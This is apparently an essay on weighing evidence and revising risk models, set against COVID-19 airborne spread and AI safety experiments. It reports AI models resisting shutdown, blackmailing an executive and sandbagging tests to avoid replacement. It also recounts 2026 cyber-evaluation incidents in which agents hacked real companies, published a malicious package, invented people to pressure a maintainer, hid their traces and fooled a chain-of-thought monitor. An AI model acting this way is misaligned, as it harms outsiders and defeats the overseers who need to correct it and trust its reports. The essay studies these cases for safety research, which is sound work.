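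Institutions can also look for precautions for which the models predict different results. Plastic screens between desks should help under the droplet model because they block spray, but under the aerosol model they may do harm by obstructing ventilation. Comparing similar offices with and without screens would therefore have been more informative than another study of how far apart people sat.

### How doubts about evidence add up

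Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Its simplest form uses odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9.

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an institution gives a rival risk model a 10% chance of being right. It then receives three reports, each with a probability of 0.8 if the rival is right and 0.2 if the institution's own model is right, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, their combined ratio is 64, which raises the rival's odds from 1:9 to 64:9 and its probability to about 88%.

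The institution may have good reasons to revise its estimate by less. If all three reports rely on the same faulty records, they count as one report and the probability reaches only 31%. If each report instead has its own weakness, it might have an even chance of being uninformative. An uninformative report is equally likely under either model, with a probability of 0.5. Averaging 0.8 with 0.5 gives 0.65, and averaging 0.2 with 0.5 gives 0.35, so the likelihood ratio of each report falls from 4 to about 1.86.

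| Treatment of the three reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and independent | 64 | 88% |
| Each has an even chance of being uninformative | 6.4 | 42% |
| One shared flaw, so they count as one report | 4 | 31% |
| Each dismissed as inconclusive | 1 | 10% |

A committee can easily make the mistake in the last row. Suppose the reports arrive a few months apart. The first may be uninformative, and by itself it would raise the rival's probability only from 10% to 17%, so the committee records it as inconclusive and keeps its guidance. The committee starts again from 10% when the second report arrives, and again when the third does. Its doubts about each report were reasonable, but after all three it still gives the rival a 10% chance when it should give it 42%.

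A committee that doubts its evidence should revise its model more slowly, but it should still revise it. If the committee in this example fully trusted the reports, two would make the rival model more likely than not. If each report had an even chance of being uninformative, it would take four. It also matters whether the reports share a weakness. In the COVID-19 dispute the weaknesses mostly differed, since shared snacks could not explain the infections on the bus. Several doubtful studies together therefore deserved more weight than any one of them alone. In practice nobody knows likelihood ratios this precisely, but a committee using even rough figures has to carry forward what it learned from the last report.

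### The shutdown-resistance experiments

The same behaviour by an AI model can have several causes, and the right precaution depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of an AI agent that deletes the code monitoring it. If the agent was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough, but if it meant to escape monitoring, it would find a way round the filter. The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour later received a harmless explanation. The cases were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens, but two of them led to long disputes.

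*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems. The models ran a command to get each new problem, and partway through they learned that running it again would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

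Palisade suggested that the models might have a "preference against being shut down or replaced", according to The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’*. It also reported that the models often said they had disabled the shutdown program to finish their tasks. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that critics blamed poor training incentives and ambiguous instructions. The models had instructions to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown, and could not do both.

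Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested the critics' explanation in a similar experiment. When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro that a shutdown might come and that it should comply, it complied at once in 84% of runs. In the others it wrote about completing its task or saving its work. They then told it that the shutdown took priority over everything else, and that the way to comply was to keep running the command. With this wording, it complied in all 1,000 runs. The same wording ended resistance in o3 and the smaller o4-mini. All three models still complied when the instructions added that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. They also complied under the original wording when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems.

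Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, and some resistance remained, so it argued that ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation" (CleanTechnica, 2025). Thorstad reports that an instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its task lowered its resistance only to 67%. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over all other instructions.

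The 67% result is Palisade's best evidence because the instructions already said which order to follow. The DeepMind researchers did not test Grok 4. But if Grok 4 strongly preferred to stay on, adding one more sentence should not have removed nearly all of its resistance. Each side can still defend its explanation. Supporters of the survival explanation can say that the preference is real but weak enough for a firm order to override, while supporters of the ambiguity explanation can attribute any remaining resistance to instructions that were still unclear. By Lakatos's test, neither reply does much to support its explanation until it predicts something new.

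The models may also have reasoned correctly that they could not finish the task if they were switched off, without valuing their survival for its own sake. Clear instructions would stop this behaviour too, so the DeepMind results do not rule out this explanation. Such reasoning would be more worrying than confusion, because it could recur in any task without such instructions.

Changing who bears the cost of a decision would help to separate these explanations. An AI model that values its own survival should resist more when the shutdown affects itself than when it affects some other program. One that cares about the task should resist equally in both cases, and stop once nothing is left to finish. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, ran tests of this kind on 15 newer models and found evidence for both:

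- On a short knowledge test, agents gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.
- When labelling transcripts to train a lie detector, agents mislabelled deceptive ones in 21% of runs if the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% if it would monitor another agent or a human employee.
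- Agents resisted an order to uninstall themselves and delete their memory in 10% of runs, but in 54% if the memory also held a clinic's only copy of its notes.
- Agents resisted a cost cut in 51% of runs when it would remove the agent, and in 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool.

Unclear instructions or loyalty to the task don't easily explain the first two results, and self-preservation doesn't easily explain the last two. The cause also seems to vary between models. Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked the outcome its user wanted 39 percentage points less often when the threat was restriction instead of permanent deletion, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's behavior barely changed. These results can't establish why o3 resisted shutdown in 2025, but they suggest that participants in the dispute were wrong to look for one explanation of shutdown resistance in all AI models.

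### The blackmail experiments

In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email account. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the AI model down. Claude threatened to expose the affair in up to 96% of runs, according to Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic named this kind of behaviour "agentic misalignment". Its original study found that a threat of replacement, or a conflict between the AI model's goal and the company's plans, was enough to produce harmful actions. On this first explanation, Claude used blackmail to stay in operation or protect its goal.

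In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations for the behaviour: later training had accidentally rewarded it, it was a side effect of training for other skills, or safety training had left a gap. The researchers mainly blamed a gap. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, so when Claude acted alone with software tools, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text about how AIs behave. They thought much of this came from science fiction. On the social network X, Anthropic said more bluntly that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

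The two explanations partly answer different questions, since one is about what Claude was trying to achieve and the other is about where it learned to behave that way. Both could be true if Claude learned from fiction that AIs fight for survival and then did the same. If stories about hostile AIs are the source, better training text should largely solve the problem. But if blackmail follows from pursuing a goal competently, it may return as AI models become more capable, whatever text they are trained on.

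Anthropic's main evidence is that its remedies worked. Training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is weak evidence about the cause, because good examples might also suppress a habit that Claude had picked up from stories about human blackmailers, or from being rewarded for getting results. Another remedy, training on chats in which Claude advised people about ethical dilemmas, worked very well without any stories about AIs.

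Two other tests are more informative. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. This supports the idea that safety training had attached to the Claude character and that worse tendencies lay underneath, but not that those tendencies came from science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues also found that further training with rewards made a model safer, and concluded that such training had not caused the problem. But they used exercises designed to teach harmlessness, so the result does not rule out that training with rewards on other tasks, such as coding, caused the problem as a side effect.

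Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of training text by building small language models from scratch. They asked each model to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of written scenarios. The model trained on ordinary text chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. So training text about AI does affect a model's choices. But the rate was still 31% with most of that text removed, which suggests that stories about hostile AIs were not the only source. After safety training, the model given extra documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which the simple version of the explanation does not predict. The results also come from multiple-choice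 questions put to small models, so they may be a poor guide to how a large model acts with access to a company's email account.

There is also evidence against the first explanation. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied the blackmail scenario by resampling, or rerunning AI models from chosen points in their reasoning to see what changed the outcome. Removing sentences about self-preservation made almost no difference to whether the models went on to blackmail, while removing sentences that formed a plan mattered more. But these were Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, not Claude. The result also counts against the first explanation only if a motive would appear in the written reasoning, an auxiliary assumption that a supporter of that explanation could reject.

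The scenario's wording also mattered. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% of runs to 18% when researchers removed an instruction telling the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The instruction might have prompted strategic reasoning or made the scene read more like a story about a rebellious machine, and the result fits both explanations.

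To test the later explanation, a developer could train two large models identically, except that one is trained without fiction or commentary about hostile AIs, and put both in the blackmail scenario. If they blackmailed equally often, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. A third model, trained without stories of human blackmail, would show whether stories about AI matter in particular. To test the first explanation, the developer could keep the affair and the office drama the same but have the executive plan to shut down an unrelated program. If the AI model still blackmailed him as often, it would be hard to argue that it was protecting itself.

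### Contradiction without refutation

An institution that waits for a risk model to be refuted may wait indefinitely, because someone can always blame a conflicting result on some assumption other than the model itself. A more usable definition is that evidence contradicts a risk model when two conditions are met. First, a stated rival model makes the evidence clearly more likely, even after fairly allowing for doubts about the evidence. Second, the model's defenders have no explanation for the evidence that has passed a new test. A stated rival is necessary because a surprising result may be equally unlikely under every available model.

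By this definition, the bus outbreak contradicted the droplet model of COVID-19 without refuting it, and infections at close range contradicted neither model. The DeepMind results contradict the claim that o3 has a strong drive to survive. Zhang and colleagues' knowledge-test result contradicts the claim that shutdown resistance is only confusion about instructions. All the main explanations of the blackmail predict that Anthropic's training stories would succeed, so that success contradicts none of them.

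Investigators can apply the same approach to a new incident by writing down what each explanation predicts before they run the next test. Kimi K2 Thinking, an AI model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had to add an automatic error check to some software, and errors already in the code then blocked its work. In 13% of runs it got round the check instead of fixing the errors. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how investigators compared two explanations. If the model was avoiding effort, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. It never advised anyone else to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task. The investigators also looked for signs that the model was hiding its conduct and found none, but accepted that it might have recognised that it was being tested.

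*Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind that essay, notes that nobody can directly observe why an AI model acted as it did. It therefore relies on agreement between independent experiments, whose likelihood ratios can be multiplied because the experiments are independent. When such experiments contradict each other, an institution should lower its confidence in its risk model and look for a test that better distinguishes between the possible explanations. Whether it should also change its precautions in the meantime depends on how much harm too little or too much caution would do.

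## The 2026 AI testing incidents and their revised explanation

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic changed its explanation of why its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers. It published both explanations and the experiments that led to the change, so outsiders can follow the correction in unusual detail.

### Anthropic's first explanation

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

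All three incidents happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, built the test environment. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected to the internet.

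- Claude Opus 4.7, after failing to complete the exercise as intended, attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. It did this in four separate runs and took user data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen real machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
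- An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target, broke into an unrelated company's application, and stopped once it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they encountered were part of the simulation. If this mistaken belief was the cause, the main remedies were to seal the test environments properly, watch them more closely and tell models which systems they may attack.

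The post that proposed the first explanation also contained some of the evidence against it. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then dismissed this concern for weak reasons, including that the computers gave the year as 2026. It tried to find money for a phone number so that it could open the account it needed. Anthropic wrote that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise, and that the model's conduct fell short whatever it believed.

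Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, was the only one that stopped by itself. The company thought more advanced models might respond better to signs that a target was real, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI had a similar incident in the same week. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

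In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

In this case, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI does not list a false statement about internet access among the causes, though this was a large part of Anthropic's explanation. It does list a hard task and some faulty prompts, which led agents to conclude that the challenge had no solution within its intended scope. But AISI added that in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

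The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet and the missing filters. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but they applied to every model in the exercise. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, while the other five models did so in none of their 44. The numbers are small, but something about Mythos 5 seems to have mattered as well.

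AISI was more cautious than Anthropic about what the model had believed, writing that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real and that its analysis so far gave a mixed picture. Anthropic's first public response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. It still treated the problem mainly as one of test design.

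### The September revision

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) began to revise the company's July explanation. Anthropic now blamed the incidents on a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, which it called motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it had not yet established whether the models had knowingly disregarded the signs that their surroundings were real.

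Anthropic published the full revision on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It added a fourth incident, from January, which the July search had missed. Staff found the missing records in August while collecting material for METR's planned independent investigation. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but another misconfiguration stopped the command for giving up from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, and it also broke into a third party's machine during the run.

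Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Anthropic's new diagnosis was "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified what they were doing, and "recklessness", meaning that they kept trying to solve their task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also took back its earlier claim, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". The July explanation had relied on the models' chains of thought, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation.

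### Why the experiments outweigh what the model said

When a model writes "this is a simulation" and then attacks, the belief may have caused the attack, or the model may have been going to attack anyway and produced the belief as a justification. Reading more of the chain of thought cannot show which explanation is right, because the model would write the same sentences in both cases. Changing the evidence about whether it is in a simulation can help distinguish them. If the belief is the cause, a model that starts to doubt it should attack less.

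Anthropic tested this with resampling experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript:

1. The researchers chose two moments in the run. At action 58 the model was still looking around and had done nothing harmful. At action 67 it was about to commit itself to publishing the package.
2. They edited what the model had just seen so that it pointed more clearly to the real internet or to a simulation, for example by changing the security certificates.
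3. They let the model carry on for five turns, while another Claude model imitated the replies of the outside systems.
4. They repeated this many times and used an automated grader to count what the model said and what it did, with and without the edits.

At action 67, evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. This is discriminating evidence, as defined in the last section, because the July explanation predicts a large fall in the second share and the rival explanation predicts little change. In one run the model wrote that the target might be real or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

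Anthropic also tried a more explicit edit, adding a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. After this, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. So the model's view of its surroundings did have some influence on what it did. As a defender of the July explanation could argue, Mythos 5 may still have thought a simulation more likely than not after the weaker clues, and stopped only when it could no longer believe this. But that no longer excuses the model, because attacking a target that might well belong to a stranger is reckless even if the attacker thinks it probably doesn't.

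The researchers next showed each piece of evidence from the run, by itself, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies identified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, while the model in the original run had clearly identified only 1% of them as such. Some of this gap is reasonable, because Anthropic had told the original model that there was no internet and the copies started without that assumption. But many separate signs of a real system should eventually have outweighed one sentence in the instructions. Much like the committee with its three reports in the earlier example, Mythos 5 explained each sign away and did not take it into account when judging the next.

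Mythos 5's answers to direct questions depended on when and how the researchers asked. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. When the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27%. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited itself in only 7%. At least some of these answers cannot have been honest reports of what it believed.

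Anthropic ranks its methods somewhat differently. It wrote that in practice it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It was less sure of resampling, because edited transcripts are artificial and a rerun may simply continue bad behaviour already in the transcript. These concerns are fair when estimating how often a model would attack in real life. They matter less when comparing conditions, because the edited and unedited reruns are artificial in much the same way, and Anthropic itself has most confidence in such comparisons. Researchers also cannot use the chain of thought to settle a dispute about whether it is reliable.

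Another experiment points to a simpler mechanism than self-deception. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model keeps doing what it has recently been doing and interprets new evidence in that light.

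Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tools detected a signal that the environment was real. Their output sometimes includes fabricated details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

### Three models, three mistakes

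The July post gave one main explanation for all three incidents. Resampling showed that the models had gone wrong in different ways.

| Model | What it said about its target | What made little difference | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Signs that the internet was real | A flat statement that the host was live |
| Internal research model | Simulated, after long deliberation | Seeing a real company's name (5.5% of reruns stopped) | The words "this is real" placed in its own reasoning, in effect (100%) |
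| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A record showing a long-established business | A note from the operator forbidding access (100%) |

When asked whether it was dealing with a real operating company, Opus 4.7 said yes 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also said that it had permission to be there. When the researchers added a banner to the site saying that access was not permitted, the share of runs in which the model touched the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and in most of those it only read pages. When they asked who had granted the permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. A clear list of permitted targets probably would have helped this model, but better labels saying "this is the real internet" would not have.

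The July explanation fits the internal research model best. That model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and its conclusion clearly affected what it did. But its testing was lopsided. It counted 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy counted 66%. It also seems to have attacked partly because its instructions didn't let it abandon a broken task without penalty. When Anthropic changed them to allow this, the model abandoned the task in every rerun, within four turns of its target going down.

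The model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, turned out to be partly luck. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, it would have taken about 130 actions for the model to become more likely than not to stop. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

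### Tests of newer models

To see whether the problem persisted, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

The company attached several caveats. An automated auditor ran the exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed test would probably have given lower rates. Nobody knows how often impossible tasks with unclear permissions come up in real use. The models' statements that they were in a simulation were also correct, which makes the result hard to interpret.

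The newer models did better than Mythos 5, but not better than every model before it. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order of the models, but these figures do not support the suggestion made in July that more advanced models respond more appropriately. The trend was better in a separate set of tasks that tempted models to break out of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

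Anthropic also reported that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had written that their environment was fake. This offers limited reassurance, because whenever Mythos 5 did severe harm in this exercise, it too had described either the whole environment as simulated or the people in it as bots or actors, and the resampling experiments had already shown that such statements did not reliably explain its behaviour.

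Anthropic ran a more direct test by replaying the original incidents with the newer models, and the results were mixed. Opus 5 declined to continue in every rerun from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but it continued almost every time from the point where the internal research model had begun acting against its neighbours. Mythos 5.1 declined in about three-quarters or more of the reruns at each of the three decision points Anthropic tried.

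### The monitor and the missing test

Anthropic uses an AI model to monitor records of its agents' work after the fact and flag sabotage or unusually reckless behaviour. On the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions and would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had written at length that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the chain of thought, leaving only the instructions, the actions and their results, the flag rate rose to about 50%.

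The failure has the same source as the July explanation. Anthropic's staff and its monitor both accepted the description of the situation in the model's reasoning. Deleting the reasoning would not be a general solution, since the monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. Other defences did better. The filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three original incidents, and the monitors it has since built to stop such actions as they happen caught them reliably.

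Anthropic's pre-release tests had not warned of behaviour this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. It now includes such an exercise in its standard pre-release tests, and expects other gaps remain.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic then looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model had justified reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that the websites it was using were only simulated. The websites were indeed simulated, as is much of the model's training, and Anthropic thinks that training in simulations may bias its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. But the behaviour became rarer as training went on, so training did not obviously reward it.

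Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure at impossible tasks, and the second's left them out. Staff suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

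Anthropic supported this by giving a partly trained Mythos 5 a wider range of such exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, this version averaged 2.8 and the released version averaged 4.1. As with the blackmail experiments, a remedy that works is only weak evidence about the original cause, but the comparison does show that Anthropic could have reduced the problem with methods it already had.

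In August the company had put more emphasis on reward hacking. It trained a model on 80 exercises that were open to cheating. In a simplified re-creation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the whole attack in 38% of runs. None of Anthropic's released models, including Mythos 5, did so. The experiment shows that heavy reward hacking can produce this sort of behaviour, but not that it caused the incidents.

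### AISI's replays

AISI published its own experiments on 23 October. Järviniemi and colleagues started from the moment Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code to the open-source project. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to say, in up to 16 ways, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses.

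After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every run with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, and it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Some of Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated would fail the likelihood test. The project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent. But a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file, so it favours neither possibility. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would have led to both conclusions.

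The two sets of experiments seem to conflict on what stops Mythos 5. In Anthropic's, one plain sentence about the real internet ended the original attack, while in AISI's, 16 edits had no effect. The scenarios differed, and Anthropic put its sentence in the last thing the model had read, whereas AISI put its edits in a summary that moved further back with every turn. The difference in position would fit the momentum effect, though nobody has tested the two set-ups against each other.

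AISI also found the gap between words and actions in five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the problem goes beyond one model or one company's training. The exception was Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which did not attack, and AISI thinks this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. Anthropic's assessment of the AISI incident appeared the same day. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. The effects of better training should also hold in situations a model believes are real, but simulations are a poor way to check that.

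Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine runs in which Mythos 5 acted against outsiders. The company's language was much harsher than in July. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarizes the assessment's findings as severe overreach and dishonesty.

### What Anthropic revised and what it kept

Anthropic took 32 days to add faults in the models to its explanation and 41 days to withdraw its claim about what the models had believed. The WHO took nearly 21 months to change its description of COVID-19 from "NOT airborne" to "airborne". Anthropic had a great advantage because it held complete records of each incident and could replay the decisive moments as often as it liked. Researchers studying COVID-19 could not rerun the Skagit County choir rehearsal with the windows open to see whether fewer people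 were infected.

Outside events prompted much of the work. OpenAI's disclosure led to the first search, and preparing records for METR revealed the fourth incident. But the new diagnosis of the original incidents did not depend on new facts about them. Anthropic already had the transcripts, and had quoted some of the most damaging lines in July. It did not yet have the experiments, and it says it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That was a good reason to publish the facts before the analysis was complete, but Anthropic did not have to say what the models had believed. AISI disclosed its own incident a week after discovering it and left that question open. The July explanation also suited Anthropic because it put most of the blame on a faulty set-up rather than on the product, although the company promised to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

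The operational explanation is now part of a broader one. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed, which is almost certainly correct. But a better-behaved model would also have prevented them, even in the same unsealed environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stayed closer to the July view even after the revision. It called the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain because one partner had built all four tests. The AISI incident counts against this reading, since AISI ran that test itself and had deliberately opened the internet connection.

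Many of the practical changes came before the new diagnosis. By 31 August Anthropic had built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test as they happen, and had asked its partners to confirm that every exercise can be solved. It also told them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a description can turn out to be false. The new diagnosis led to further tests and training aimed at the models' own behaviour, which a purely operational explanation would not have called for.

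Anthropic kept its claim that the incidents did not reveal a new kind of misalignment. It had seen milder forms before, as when Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing in a simulated business. In all four incidents, one copy of Claude had worked alone on its assigned task, without coordinating with other agents or trying to evade oversight. These are useful criteria, but in its September post Anthropic applied them only to its own four incidents and left the AISI incident for later. At AISI, one agent had altered the traces of its actions. Another had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and some of those agents later used the accounts it had left behind. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". Leaving out the AISI incident made Anthropic's claim easier to defend, although Anthropic could reply that the agents there were still only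 trying to finish their task and that they deceived strangers, not their overseers.

The classification matters in practice because Anthropic believes its current training methods can probably fix the faults it has identified. It also judged in September that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But the simulated tasks that gave models a reason to break out of their test environment involved programming and data work, not hacking, and Anthropic concluded from them that the behaviour was "not unique to cyber settings". Because a model could not complete those tasks without probing or breaking the boundary, the results are weak evidence of how often the problem would arise in everyday use, but they make it harder to treat the behaviour as peculiar to badly built hacking exercises.

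Anthropic wrote both explanations of its own incidents and relied heavily on automated graders whose output it could not fully check by hand. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can repeat parts of the analysis. Its agreement with METR allows for an eight-week investigation, which the two can extend. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR its own transcripts.

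## How much evidence should be needed before acting

AISI tightened the isolation of its test environments while it still could not say what Mythos 5 had believed about its targets. It needed much less evidence for the new precautions than for a statement about the model's beliefs, because unnecessary isolation wastes some engineering time, while a wrong diagnosis can mislead everyone who relies on it. An evidential threshold is how probable a claim must be before an institution asserts it or acts on it. An institution should usually set a high threshold for asserting that a danger exists, but it can set a very low one for taking precautions that require few resources.

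### Asserting a danger and acting on it

Suppose a health agency thinks there is a 30% chance that a new virus spreads through the air. It can't honestly announce that the virus is airborne or that it isn't, but it can say that airborne spread is possible and advise people to open windows. If the agency requires as much evidence for advice as for a firm statement, it won't give that advice until it is ready to call the virus airborne. In April 2020, the WHO's advisers wanted direct proof, which was reasonable to require for a firm statement but not for advice on ventilation.

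The committee in the earlier example shows how long this can take. It gave a rival risk model a 10% chance of being right, and each report it received had an even chance of being uninformative. If the committee won't endorse the rival model until its probability reaches 95%, it needs nine such reports. If one arrives every three months, that takes more than two years. Some precautions are worth taking at 10%, and if the committee holds them back until 95%, it will take them two years late even if it judges every report correctly.

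Using one threshold can also lead an institution to overstate a danger. Officials who want to act on a danger they think is 30% likely to be real may feel they have to present it as fact. If it turns out not to be real, people have a reason to discount the next warning.

### The argument from inductive risk

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot decide how much evidence is enough without making a moral judgement. His essay *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) reaches this conclusion in four steps:

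1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

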